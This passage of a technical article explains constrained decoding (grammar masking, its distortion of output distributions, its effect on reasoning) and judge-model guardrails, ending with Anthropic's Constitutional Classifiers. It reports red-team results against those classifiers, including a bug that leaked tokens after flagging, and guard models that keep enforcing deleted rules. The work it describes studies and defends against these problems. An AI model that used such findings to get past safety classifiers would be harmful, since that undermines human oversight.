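An estimate that is too high preserves the guarantee but can exclude good answers. SWYB adds up the tokens needed for each grammar symbol separately, so it might count three tokens for `]]]` when the vocabulary has a single token for all three brackets. With two tokens left, it would then discard a text that could have finished within the limit. According to one passage of the paper, no completion fits when the estimate exceeds the remaining tokens. This is true only if the estimate is exact, and the paper's limitations section includes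 the caveat that a shorter completion may exist.

Collura and colleagues tested SWYB on 100 JSON tasks, 1,034 database questions and 6,185 instructions for drones, which the model had to translate into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. They set the limit at 120 tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they obtained these results:

| | JSON | SQL | Temporal logic |
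| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid syntax, model alone | 63.7% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| Valid syntax, SWYB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct for the task, model alone | 57.1% (fits the schema) | 53.8% | 22.1% |
| Correct for the task, SWYB | 100% (fits the schema) | 61.1% | 29.6% |
| Time per answer, model alone | 1.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.29 s |
| Time per answer, SWYB | 3.96 s | 9.92 s | 1.69 s |

Preparing the SQL grammar for queries nested up to three deep also took 3 hours and 40 minutes. Preparing a JSON schema took 0.29 seconds on average. Once prepared, a grammar can serve any number of requests.

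Much of the gain in accuracy comes from beam search. When the researchers used one SQL beam instead of four and switched off the score adjustment, all queries still had valid syntax, but only 22.1% returned the right result, far fewer than with the model alone. With a single beam, the decoder more often has to use a token that fits the grammar but has a low probability under the model. Repeated sampling did well by comparison. The researchers generated ten SQL queries per question, discarded the invalid ones and picked one of the rest. All of the resulting queries had valid syntax, 57.5% were correct, and each took 8.9 seconds.

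The JSON comparison is harder to interpret. With a limit of 120 tokens, five other constrained decoders produced valid JSON in 88% to 96% of cases. When four of them were given 4,096 tokens, 95% to 100% of answers were valid JSON, but only 79% to 93% fitted the schema. Collura and colleagues attribute the failures to decoders that keep opening nested structures without closing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the larger Llama model every SynCode answer was valid JSON, and so had closed all its brackets, yet 17% didn't fit the schema. In those cases, SynCode must have enforced a looser rule than the schema.

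The choice of grammar may account for much of the difference. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used the same JSON tasks to compare a general JSON grammar with grammars generated from each schema. The schema-based grammars did significantly better for every model tested.

### How many real schemas the engines support

An engine can enforce a schema only if it can translate the schema into an automaton or a grammar. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, commercial systems and other sources, and tested engines on most of them. With each engine, a small Llama model wrote one answer per schema. An engine failed if it rejected the schema, produced an answer that didn't fit the schema, or took more than 40 seconds for either preparation or generation. The table shows the percentage of schemas for which each engine produced a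 valid answer.

| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 59 | 79 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 29 | 52 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 3 | 28 | 9 |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Outlines did worse than unconstrained generation on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it ran out of time. The researchers host the benchmark in Guidance's code repository, so results that put Guidance first call for some caution.

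A valid answer doesn't prove that the engine enforced the whole schema, since the model may have complied without help. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid examples for 45 groups of features. XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it allowed at least one invalid answer in 38 groups. Guidance allowed invalid answers in only one group, but it failed to process at least one schema in 25 groups.

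For a guardrail, it is safer for an engine to reject a schema than to accept it and ignore part of it. The programmer finds out about a rejection before launch, but if the engine ignores part of the airline's schema, the airline relies on a rule that nobody enforces. OpenAI's engine was strict. It accepted only 9% of the largest GitHub schemas in the table, but all of its answers for those it accepted were valid. With any engine, running an ordinary schema validator on the finished answer is a useful safeguard that takes little computation.

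These results date from January 2025, and later tests suggest that support has improved but remains incomplete. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar running in vLLM could process 798 of 851 test schemas (94%). The other 53 used keywords for special text formats, multiples of a number or lists without duplicates. Lists without duplicates are difficult for a stack automaton because each new item must differ from all earlier ones, and the automaton can read only the top of its stack. Multiples of a whole number are easier because a finite automaton can track the remainder.

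*DConstrain* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Its decoder failed on 1,072 schemas (18.6%). About three quarters of the failures involved schema features it could not handle, and nearly all the rest exceeded limits on time, memory or size.

### Rules about types

A context-free grammar can require a program to have the right form, but it can't in general ensure that the program declares each variable before using it or uses a number where one is needed. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention Synchromesh, a decoder that adds these scope and type rules when a model writes code. Collura and colleagues describe a newer method for TypeScript, a programming language with declared types.

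The decoder has to look ahead to apply a type rule to each token. Suppose the airline's assistant is writing code to store a number and has written `let n: number = booking.`, with the field `name` as a possible next token. A name is text, but the token can still be valid because the model could continue with `.length`, which gives the number of characters in the name. The decoder must therefore check whether any sequence of further operations leads to a value of the right type. A program that follows the type rules may still not do what the customer asked for.

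### Required and forbidden words

Forbidding a word such as "fee" is simple. The word's automaton reaches its third state after the letters "fe", and the mask then removes every token that begins with "e". The mask also removes any token that contains "fee". The model can't write "fee" in any answer, but masking has the same weaknesses as the word list.

A required word needs a different approach. If every confirmation has to include the word "non-refundable", the mask can exclude the end-of-text token until the word has appeared, so any finished answer will contain it. However, the model may reach the length limit without using the word. Requiring several words also makes the automaton larger, because it has to record which of them have appeared. For ten words, there are 1,024 possible combinations.

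NeuroLogic, which Cai and colleagues list as a method for keyword constraints, handles combined conditions such as "include 'refund' or 'repayment', and avoid 'fee'". It develops several partial texts in parallel and favours those that satisfy more conditions. This steers the model towards the required words early, but the search can still end without satisfying every condition.

Ctrl-G instead estimates how likely each token is to lead to a text that satisfies the rule. Computing this exactly for a large language model would mean adding up the probabilities of a vast number of possible continuations. Özgü and colleagues explain that methods of this kind train a simpler probabilistic model to imitate the large one, then do the exact calculation on the simpler model. Ctrl-G also takes the remaining length into account, so it favours a required word more strongly as the limit approaches. It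 accepts only rules that a finite automaton can express, which include the "non-refundable" rule but not rules about brackets nested to any depth.

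## Does forcing a valid format change what the model says?

Masking can change the relative probabilities of complete answers, so an answer that is very unlikely under the model can become the most common one.

### The ideal target and the five-bit example

Ideally, a constrained decoder would produce the model's own answers with only the invalid ones removed. If $L$ is the set of valid answers, Özgü and colleagues define this target as

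$$P^*(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in L} P(v)} \quad \text{for } w \in L$$

and zero for every other answer. If one valid answer is twice as likely as another under the model, it is also twice as likely under the target.

Masking misses this target because it checks only whether a token can lead to a valid ending, not how probable such an ending is. A token stays available even if the format rules out nearly everything the model would write after it.

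Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with strings of five bits. The grammar allows `00000` and any string that starts with `1`, which makes 17 valid strings. The model gives all 32 strings the same probability. The first bit can be `0` or `1`, so masking picks each half the time. After a `0`, the remaining four bits must be zeros.

| String | Model alone | Target | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
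| `00000` | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings that start with `1` | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 forbidden strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from the model's distribution $P$:

$$D(q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w q(w) \log_2 \frac{q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The target distribution diverges from the model's by 0.91 bits, because the log ratio of target to model probability is $\log_2(32/17)$ for every valid string. This is the smallest divergence possible for any distribution over the valid strings. Masking gives a divergence of 2 bits, all of it from `00000`, which contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16$.

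This can also happen with the airline's tickets. Suppose the customer who owns tickets 417 and 482 now asks to cancel a stranger's ticket, 418. The model begins the number with `41` with probability 0.90 and writes `null` with probability 0.10. After `41`, it writes `8` with probability 0.99 and `7` with probability 0.01 (the numbers are invented). The mask permits `41` because 417 is a valid ticket, then removes `8`, which leaves only `7`. With masking, the output is 417 in 90% of runs. Under the target, 417 has a weight of 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 and `null` has a weight of 0.10, so 417 would appear in only about 8% of runs.

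### Where the distortion comes from

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the total distortion. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that the model gives to all permitted tokens together at step $t$. Masking divides by $\alpha_t$ at each step, so a complete valid answer has the probability

$$q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

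Taking the logarithm of $q(w)/P(w)$ and averaging over the answers that masking produces gives

$$D(q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\right]$$

In the five-bit example, $\alpha_t$ is always 1 for strings that start with `1`. For `00000`, it is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, which contribute 1 bit each, or 4 bits in total. Masking produces `00000` half the time, so the average is 2 bits, as before.

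The bias comes from differences in $\alpha_t$ between valid answers, so a small $\alpha_t$ does not always favour one over another. If every valid answer starts with `{` and the model gives that token a probability of 1%, forcing it adds 6.6 bits to the divergence but multiplies the probability of all valid answers by the same factor. The answers that gain most are those for which the mask removed the most probability, such as `00000`. Reddy and colleagues describe the bias as a push towards text that is easier to keep valid, but their formula implies something closer to the opposite.

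### Sampling more than once

The simplest way to reach the target is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards answers until one is valid. The average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of a valid answer. This is about 1.9 in the five-bit example, but 1,000 if only one answer in 1,000 is valid.

A decoder could avoid the waste if it knew how likely the model was to complete each prefix into a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this probability the prefix's expected future grammaticality. Multiplying each token's probability by the expected future grammaticality of the prefix it creates, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives the target distribution. In the five-bit example, the expected future grammaticality is 1/16 after `0` and 1 after `1`, so the first bit is `0` with probability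 1/17. For a language model, a decoder can only estimate this quantity, as Ctrl-G does.

Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), a method from 2024, estimates this probability from earlier samples. It starts by assuming that every permitted prefix will lead to valid output, then subtracts the probability of each forbidden continuation it encounters. In the five-bit example, generating `00000` once reveals all four forbidden branches, and every later sample follows the target distribution. Most grammars have far more branches. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid output, but becomes about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many. ASAp also does little for a chatbot that answers each prompt once, because the first sample comes from ordinary masking.

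Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial texts side by side. Each has a weight, which the software multiplies by $\alpha_t$ at every step to undo the division in masking. From time to time, the software drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. In the five-bit example, texts that start with `0` lose half their weight at each later step. With enough texts, the result approaches the target, but each additional text requires more computation.

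In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tested a version with ten texts on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Compared with greedy masking, it raised the score for recognising names of people, places and organisations from 0.434 to 0.578, but lowered the score for translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language) from 0.339 to 0.236. Their version also weighted texts by how well they matched the input, which may have caused the drop.

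### Going back to an earlier token

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a decoder that deletes text that leads to a dead end and tries again. In the paper's main example, a programmer wants to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a function that no longer exists, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. With masking, the model usually starts with `matrix_` and then can't write `rank`. The probability of `matrix_power` rises to 57.70%, while that of the correct function barely changes, at 20.12%.

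AdapTrack recalculates the probabilities of earlier tokens whenever it finds forbidden continuations. Once it finds that `matrix_rank` is invalid, the probability of starting with `matrix` drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps the token with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise draws a different first token. Li and colleagues prove that the sequences explored so far keep the right relative probabilities. Like ASAp, AdapTrack treats unexplored continuations as valid.

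Another test used 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had become longer in a newer version of the library. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model completed 7% of the new names correctly without constraints, 18% with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. AdapTrack's gain was smaller for whole programs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model solved 65.4% without constraints, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack.

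On the TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid, and about 60% more often when only the new names were valid. It also works poorly with streaming because the decoder can't take back a token the user has already read.

### Learning the correction in advance

Özgü and colleagues' SHIM replaces the search with a small model trained in advance. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 answers without constraints. At every token, they recorded the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token, and labelled each record by whether the finished answer was valid. The small model learns from these records to estimate how likely a token is to lead to a valid answer. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of that estimate to the token's score. It never restores a token that the mask removed, so every finished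 answer is still valid.

They tested SHIM with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. Averaged over the grammars, the results were as follows, with lower divergence meaning closer to the target:

| Method | Divergence from the target | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking with SynCode | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |
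| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |

Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar, so it might have come closer with more samples. The divergence covers only valid answers that the language model produced in 1,000 attempts, so it doesn't show what happens to rarer ones.

The results were less consistent on four database queries. SHIM usually matched or improved on masking, but on a query that joined two tables, SHIM with logistic regression had a higher divergence (0.375) than masking (0.251). ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce a single answer with the full SQL grammar.

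SHIM needs new training data for each grammar and language model. This adds little work per request when a database grammar serves thousands of requests, but it would be impractical for the airline if each customer's list of tickets counted as a new grammar.

### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues use a different approach, called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free draft, then writes the formatted answer under a mask with the draft in its prompt. This changes the target, because the draft becomes part of the text the model continues from. The permitted tokens become more probable, so the mask removes less probability. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average $\alpha_t$ rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

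Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of maths and logic problems, the average share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 32.9% with masking alone to 43.5% with drafts. The smallest model improved from 15% to 39% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 1.57 minutes to complete MATH500 with masking and 1.78 minutes with drafts.

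The second step mostly copies the draft's conclusion, even when it is wrong. For the four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, it turned at most 3.3% of wrong drafts into correct answers and lost between 16% and 27% of the correct ones. With five drafts per problem, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 47% when the draft with the highest $\alpha_t$ was chosen, compared with 50% for a majority vote.

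### Training the model on the grammar

Tuccio and colleagues' method, GrammarRL, changes the model's weights to make valid, useful answers more probable. It needs example inputs but no correct answers. For each input, the model samples three valid answers and adds one found by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each answer on how probable it is given the input and on how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Vague answers that would fit almost any input score poorly on the second measure. Training then raises the probability of the answers that score better than the others.

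Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama model, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on gloss translation, name recognition and sorting scientific abstracts by field. GrammarRL beat greedy masking in all nine combinations of model size and task, by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale. Once trained, it runs as fast as greedy masking, but a new grammar requires new training.

Beam search on the untrained model can outperform training. For name recognition with the largest model, greedy masking scored 0.752, GrammarRL 0.787 and beam search 0.857. Beam search needed about three times as much generation, but this may take less compute than training if the airline uses a grammar only occasionally.

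### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, but a schema with only an `answer` field leaves no room for them. Even the ideal target doesn't help, because it contains only answers written without working.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early paper in this dispute, compared a strict JSON mode, written format instructions, and free answers converted to the required format afterwards. Stricter formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks, while free answers scored almost the same after conversion as before. The effect depended on the task, and JSON mode clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on DDXPlus, in which the model chooses a medical diagnosis.

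dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied in the same year that the comparison was unfair, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues recount in *Constrained Decoding* (2026). Other researchers accepted that there was a problem and looked for its cause. CRANE (2025) includes a proof that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning reduces what a model can compute. Its decoder lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the structured parts. Reddy and colleagues note that this doesn't help when the required structure starts at the first token, as it does in many tool calls.

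*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it by masking. It tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open models, the request alone reduced accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and masking reduced it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those showed it without masking.

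Masking had a larger than average effect in one common case, maths answers in JSON. There, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points with the request alone and 11.0 with masking added. Some newer commercial models lost nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points from the request and 1.6 with masking, which was available only for JSON. GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 points from the request but lost 15.9 with masking, mainly because its results collapsed in formats other than JSON. Lee and colleagues tested only the smaller and cheaper commercial models.

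Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. On MATH500, they measured the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON format, and with that same prompt plus masking:

| Model | Plain prompt | Format in the prompt | Format in the prompt and masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
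| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Masking accounts for most of the loss here, but the middle column counts correct answers whether or not they follow the format. When Reddy and colleagues required answers to be both correct and valid, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% with format instructions alone and 43.6% with masking. So many of its correct answers in the middle column were probably not valid JSON. The model may have ignored the instruction and worked through the problem in ordinary text, which masking prevented.

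In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared generation with and without a mask, using the same prompt, the same required format and, in some tests, the same reasoning. One test asked models to join the last letters of several names. Each model reasoned freely, then a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted the answer with or without a mask. The mask improved accuracy for all six models in that test, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Putting the reasoning inside a JSON field worked better than free reasoning for one 8-billion-parameter model (78% against 72%) but worse for a newer 9-billion-parameter model (77% against 90%). The newer model's JSON results had a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts and runs, so the wording of the prompt may matter more than the mask.

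Small models have less capacity to spare for formatting. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following a rigid schema can be a substantial part of the task, and warns that the output may fit the schema but contain a wrong answer. A fixed format may also impair self-correction. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model scored 38% when it had to review its own work in a fixed structure, compared with 50% in free text. The constraint turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into correct ones. With so few changes, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.059$).

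Most of these results favour letting the model reason before the format applies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and reformat in a second pass, or by letting it think in a hidden scratchpad first. Reddy and colleagues found that a scratchpad was not always enough. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 63.2% of MATH500 in free text but 51.2% when a mask constrained only the final answer. It scored 62.6% when a second small model took its free answer as a draft and formatted it.

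### When a valid answer is worse than an invalid one

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, masking can't make a correct answer less likely as long as the rule permits that answer. This follows from the formula for $q(w)$, because dividing a probability by numbers no greater than 1 can't lower it. The five-bit example is consistent with this result, since masking makes each string that starts with `1` less likely than it is under the target, but no less likely than it is under the model alone.

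The proof treats malformed and valid wrong answers alike, but the difference matters for a guardrail. In the ticket example, the correct answer `null` has a probability of 10% with or without the mask. Without the mask, the model names the stranger's ticket 418 in 89% of runs, and the ownership check in `cancel_ticket` rejects the call. With the mask, the model names the customer's own ticket 417 in 90% of runs, so the check passes and the airline cancels a trip the customer wanted to keep. It would be safer to let the mask enforce only the form of the call and leave ownership to the function, which can reject ticket 418 and return the reason to the model.

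## What happens when a rule relies on another model's judgement?

The airline's rule against quoting fees depends on what a message means, so a word list or a grammar can't enforce it. Developers can use a second model to classify whether a message is about fees and have ordinary code act on the result. The second model may misclassify a message, even though the code that acts on the result is predictable.

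### Scripted dialogue in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails runs between the user and the language model. Developers write its rules in Colang, a small language for describing how conversations should proceed. Rebedea and colleagues describe three main elements of a Colang script. User canonical forms are short phrases that stand for the meaning of a user's message, such as "ask change fee". Bot canonical forms do the same for replies, such as "refer to fee page". Flows connect the two and can, for example, require "refer to fee page" whenever a user's message means "ask change fee".

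Suppose a passenger writes, "What would you charge me to fly on Friday instead?"

| Step | Result | Produced by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find similar examples | Three questions about change fees that the developer wrote earlier | Search in a vector database |
| Name the message | "ask change fee" | Language model, with the three examples in its prompt |
| Choose the next step | "refer to fee page" | Colang flow, or the language model if no flow applies |
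| Write the reply | "You'll find the current price on our website." | Language model, with the next step in its prompt |

A vector database stores each text as a list of numbers, which a learned model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. So only the third step is symbolic, and only if the developer has written a suitable flow. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel company has defined a flow for booking bus tickets, and a user asks for a flight. The language model should then produce a similar flow for flights, which no developer has checked.

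The model could also add a price in the last step, because the flow specifies that the reply should refer to the fee page but not how it should be worded. Fixed text for that reply would prevent this.

In NeMo Guardrails, the language model writes the label itself, whereas older chatbots chose one from a fixed list. The model might therefore write "ask rebooking price", which matches no flow. Rebedea and colleagues saw this problem in their 2023 tests, where GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a wide variety of labels. They recommend matching such a label to the most similar canonical form instead of requiring an exact match.

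Those tests used 231 banking questions covering 77 intents. Flows could guide the conversation even with small open models, such as a 7-billion-parameter Falcon, if the developer supplied at least three examples per canonical form. The test set represented every intent about equally, whereas real customers ask a few questions very often and most others rarely.

A flow can also call a Python function to check a message, but the safety checks supplied with the 2023 toolkit used a language model to make the judgement. One of them compared an answer with a source text. On a test set where the source supported half the answers, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another sampled several answers to the same question and checked whether they disagreed. With this check, the number of questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer or marked as doubtful rose from 13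 to 19, out of 20 built on false premises.

All these models are now obsolete, but NVIDIA's documentation still includes dialogue control. If a newer model recognises 99% of fee questions, the flow won't run for the other 1%, and rewriting the flow won't change that.

### Judge models that take a written policy

The airline could also give its policy to a judge model together with each message, and change a rule by editing that text. Newer guards such as DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in 2025, work this way. Older guards such as Llama Guard learned a fixed set of categories in training, and adding a category usually means training them again.

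In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether such models base their verdicts on the rules supplied. They first removed the whole policy. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models called nearly everything safe, so the policy text clearly affects their verdicts.

They then removed only the rules that a forbidden message had broken. The message was now permitted, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". It changed in 64% of cases with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and in 82% when that model reasoned in writing first. It changed in only 36% with DynaGuard, which has twice as many parameters and was trained specifically for this task.

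When a company deletes a rule, a judge model may go on enforcing it, whereas a check deleted from code can no longer block anything. If the airline fixes its fees for a year and deletes the ban on quoting them, for example, the model may still block messages that quote them. Li and colleagues suspect that DynaGuard relies on the position of rules and on a general sense of what is harmful. Some of its verdicts may also reflect a different reading of the remaining rules, since plain-language rules often overlap.

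In another test, they changed the order of the rules but not their content.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Verdicts that stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order, but lost 7.4 points when the order changed. GuardReasoner improved, which is also a concern because the order of the rules shouldn't affect the result.

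Written reasoning seems to help but takes time. Li and colleagues propose a guard called Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), which tries to keep the benefit while taking less time. A 32-billion-parameter model first writes out reasoning for about 40,000 training examples. Each output covers what the user wants, then which rules are relevant, and finally a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to replace the first two parts with ten internal vectors and write only the verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". To discourage the smaller model from memorising the rules' positions, the researchers designed the training data so that no two examples would have the same list of rules.

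LPG reached an average accuracy of 84.5% on policy tests, so roughly one verdict in six was wrong. It ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. An auditor can use the rule number to find the relevant clause, but it doesn't prove that the clause caused the verdict, and nobody can read the reasoning in the vectors. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that earlier guards fall short, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

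### Google's judge for tool calls

Google Cloud applies a judge model to agents' actions through a feature it calls semantic governance policies. It presents the feature as a way to write business rules in plain English without changing code, and contrasts these rules with ordinary access permissions, which are static.

Access permissions determine which tools an agent may use, but not whether a particular call is appropriate. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a feature, now in preview, that checks each tool call before it runs. A language model compares the call with a company's written rules and with the user's request. If the call fails either check, the system replaces the agent model's whole response with a denial message and logs the judging model's reasons.

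Google's example is an agent for a finance team that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one policy lets the agent send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. It also denies a deletion because the user didn't request it, even though the policy doesn't mention deletions.

Code could enforce part of this policy by comparing email addresses with a list, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph reveals quarterly results. A company could therefore use code to restrict who receives messages with attachments from the finance folder, and use the judge to check what the agent writes in its own words.

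The feature has two limits that a check in code would not have. First, the judge considers only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the developer must put facts such as the date of the earnings release into the instructions. If that date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the rule to the wrong period, whereas a function that looks up the date in a database would use the current one. Second, Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warns that because the verdicts come from a language model, "they may vary". She recommends running the judge without enforcement at first, reviewing its verdicts and keeping other controls in place. The feature also does not check streamed responses.

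Small error rates add up over many calls, as they do over repeated tries at a validator. If a judge wrongly denies 1% of permitted calls and its errors are independent, about 18% of tasks with 20 calls will have at least one wrongful denial. Some of these denials will do little harm, because the agent can try again or ask the user.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also use written rules to produce training data for a guard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules form a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

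The constitution becomes a classifier in several steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model filters out any refusals among the examples.
4. Software adds variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples, and a model writes further attempts to get around the rules.
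5. Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier could learn to block the whole subject. Anyone can read the constitution to see what the classifier is supposed to do, but the classifier's weights determine its actual behaviour. The classifier also needs new data and training before a changed rule takes effect, unlike a judge that receives the policy with each message.

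The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold is a simple symbolic rule, but it depends on an estimate that a learned model makes from only part of the answer.

The code around a classifier can fail too. In tests by outside participants, one report seemed to show a way around the whole system. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

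In automated tests, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to obtain forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. It also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its main classifier, called an exchange classifier, judges an answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This improved detection but used more compute, so they added a lighter check that runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because flagged exchanges are examined further instead of being refused.

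In the final system, the check that uses less compute is a linear probe. The main model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, as it generates text. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

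A score for each token would fluctuate, and one unusual word could stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens during training. They also give more weight to positions where the probe's harm score is high. Otherwise the probe would learn to give a harmless opening a high score because some answers that begin that way turn harmful later.

If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier runs and the system combines the two scores:

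$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe flagged 5.5% of the traffic and sent it to the second classifier. Based on the combined score, the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so it would have allowed more than 99% of what the probe flagged.

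Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A method counts as a serious weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
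| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions changed between rounds. Testers outside the reward programme found methods that worked across most questions against the third system, though only with great effort and automated tools.

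Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version with 0.05% for the new one, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table. Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, and the final system refused more than the two intermediate ones. However, the 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate for harmless requests should be no higher.

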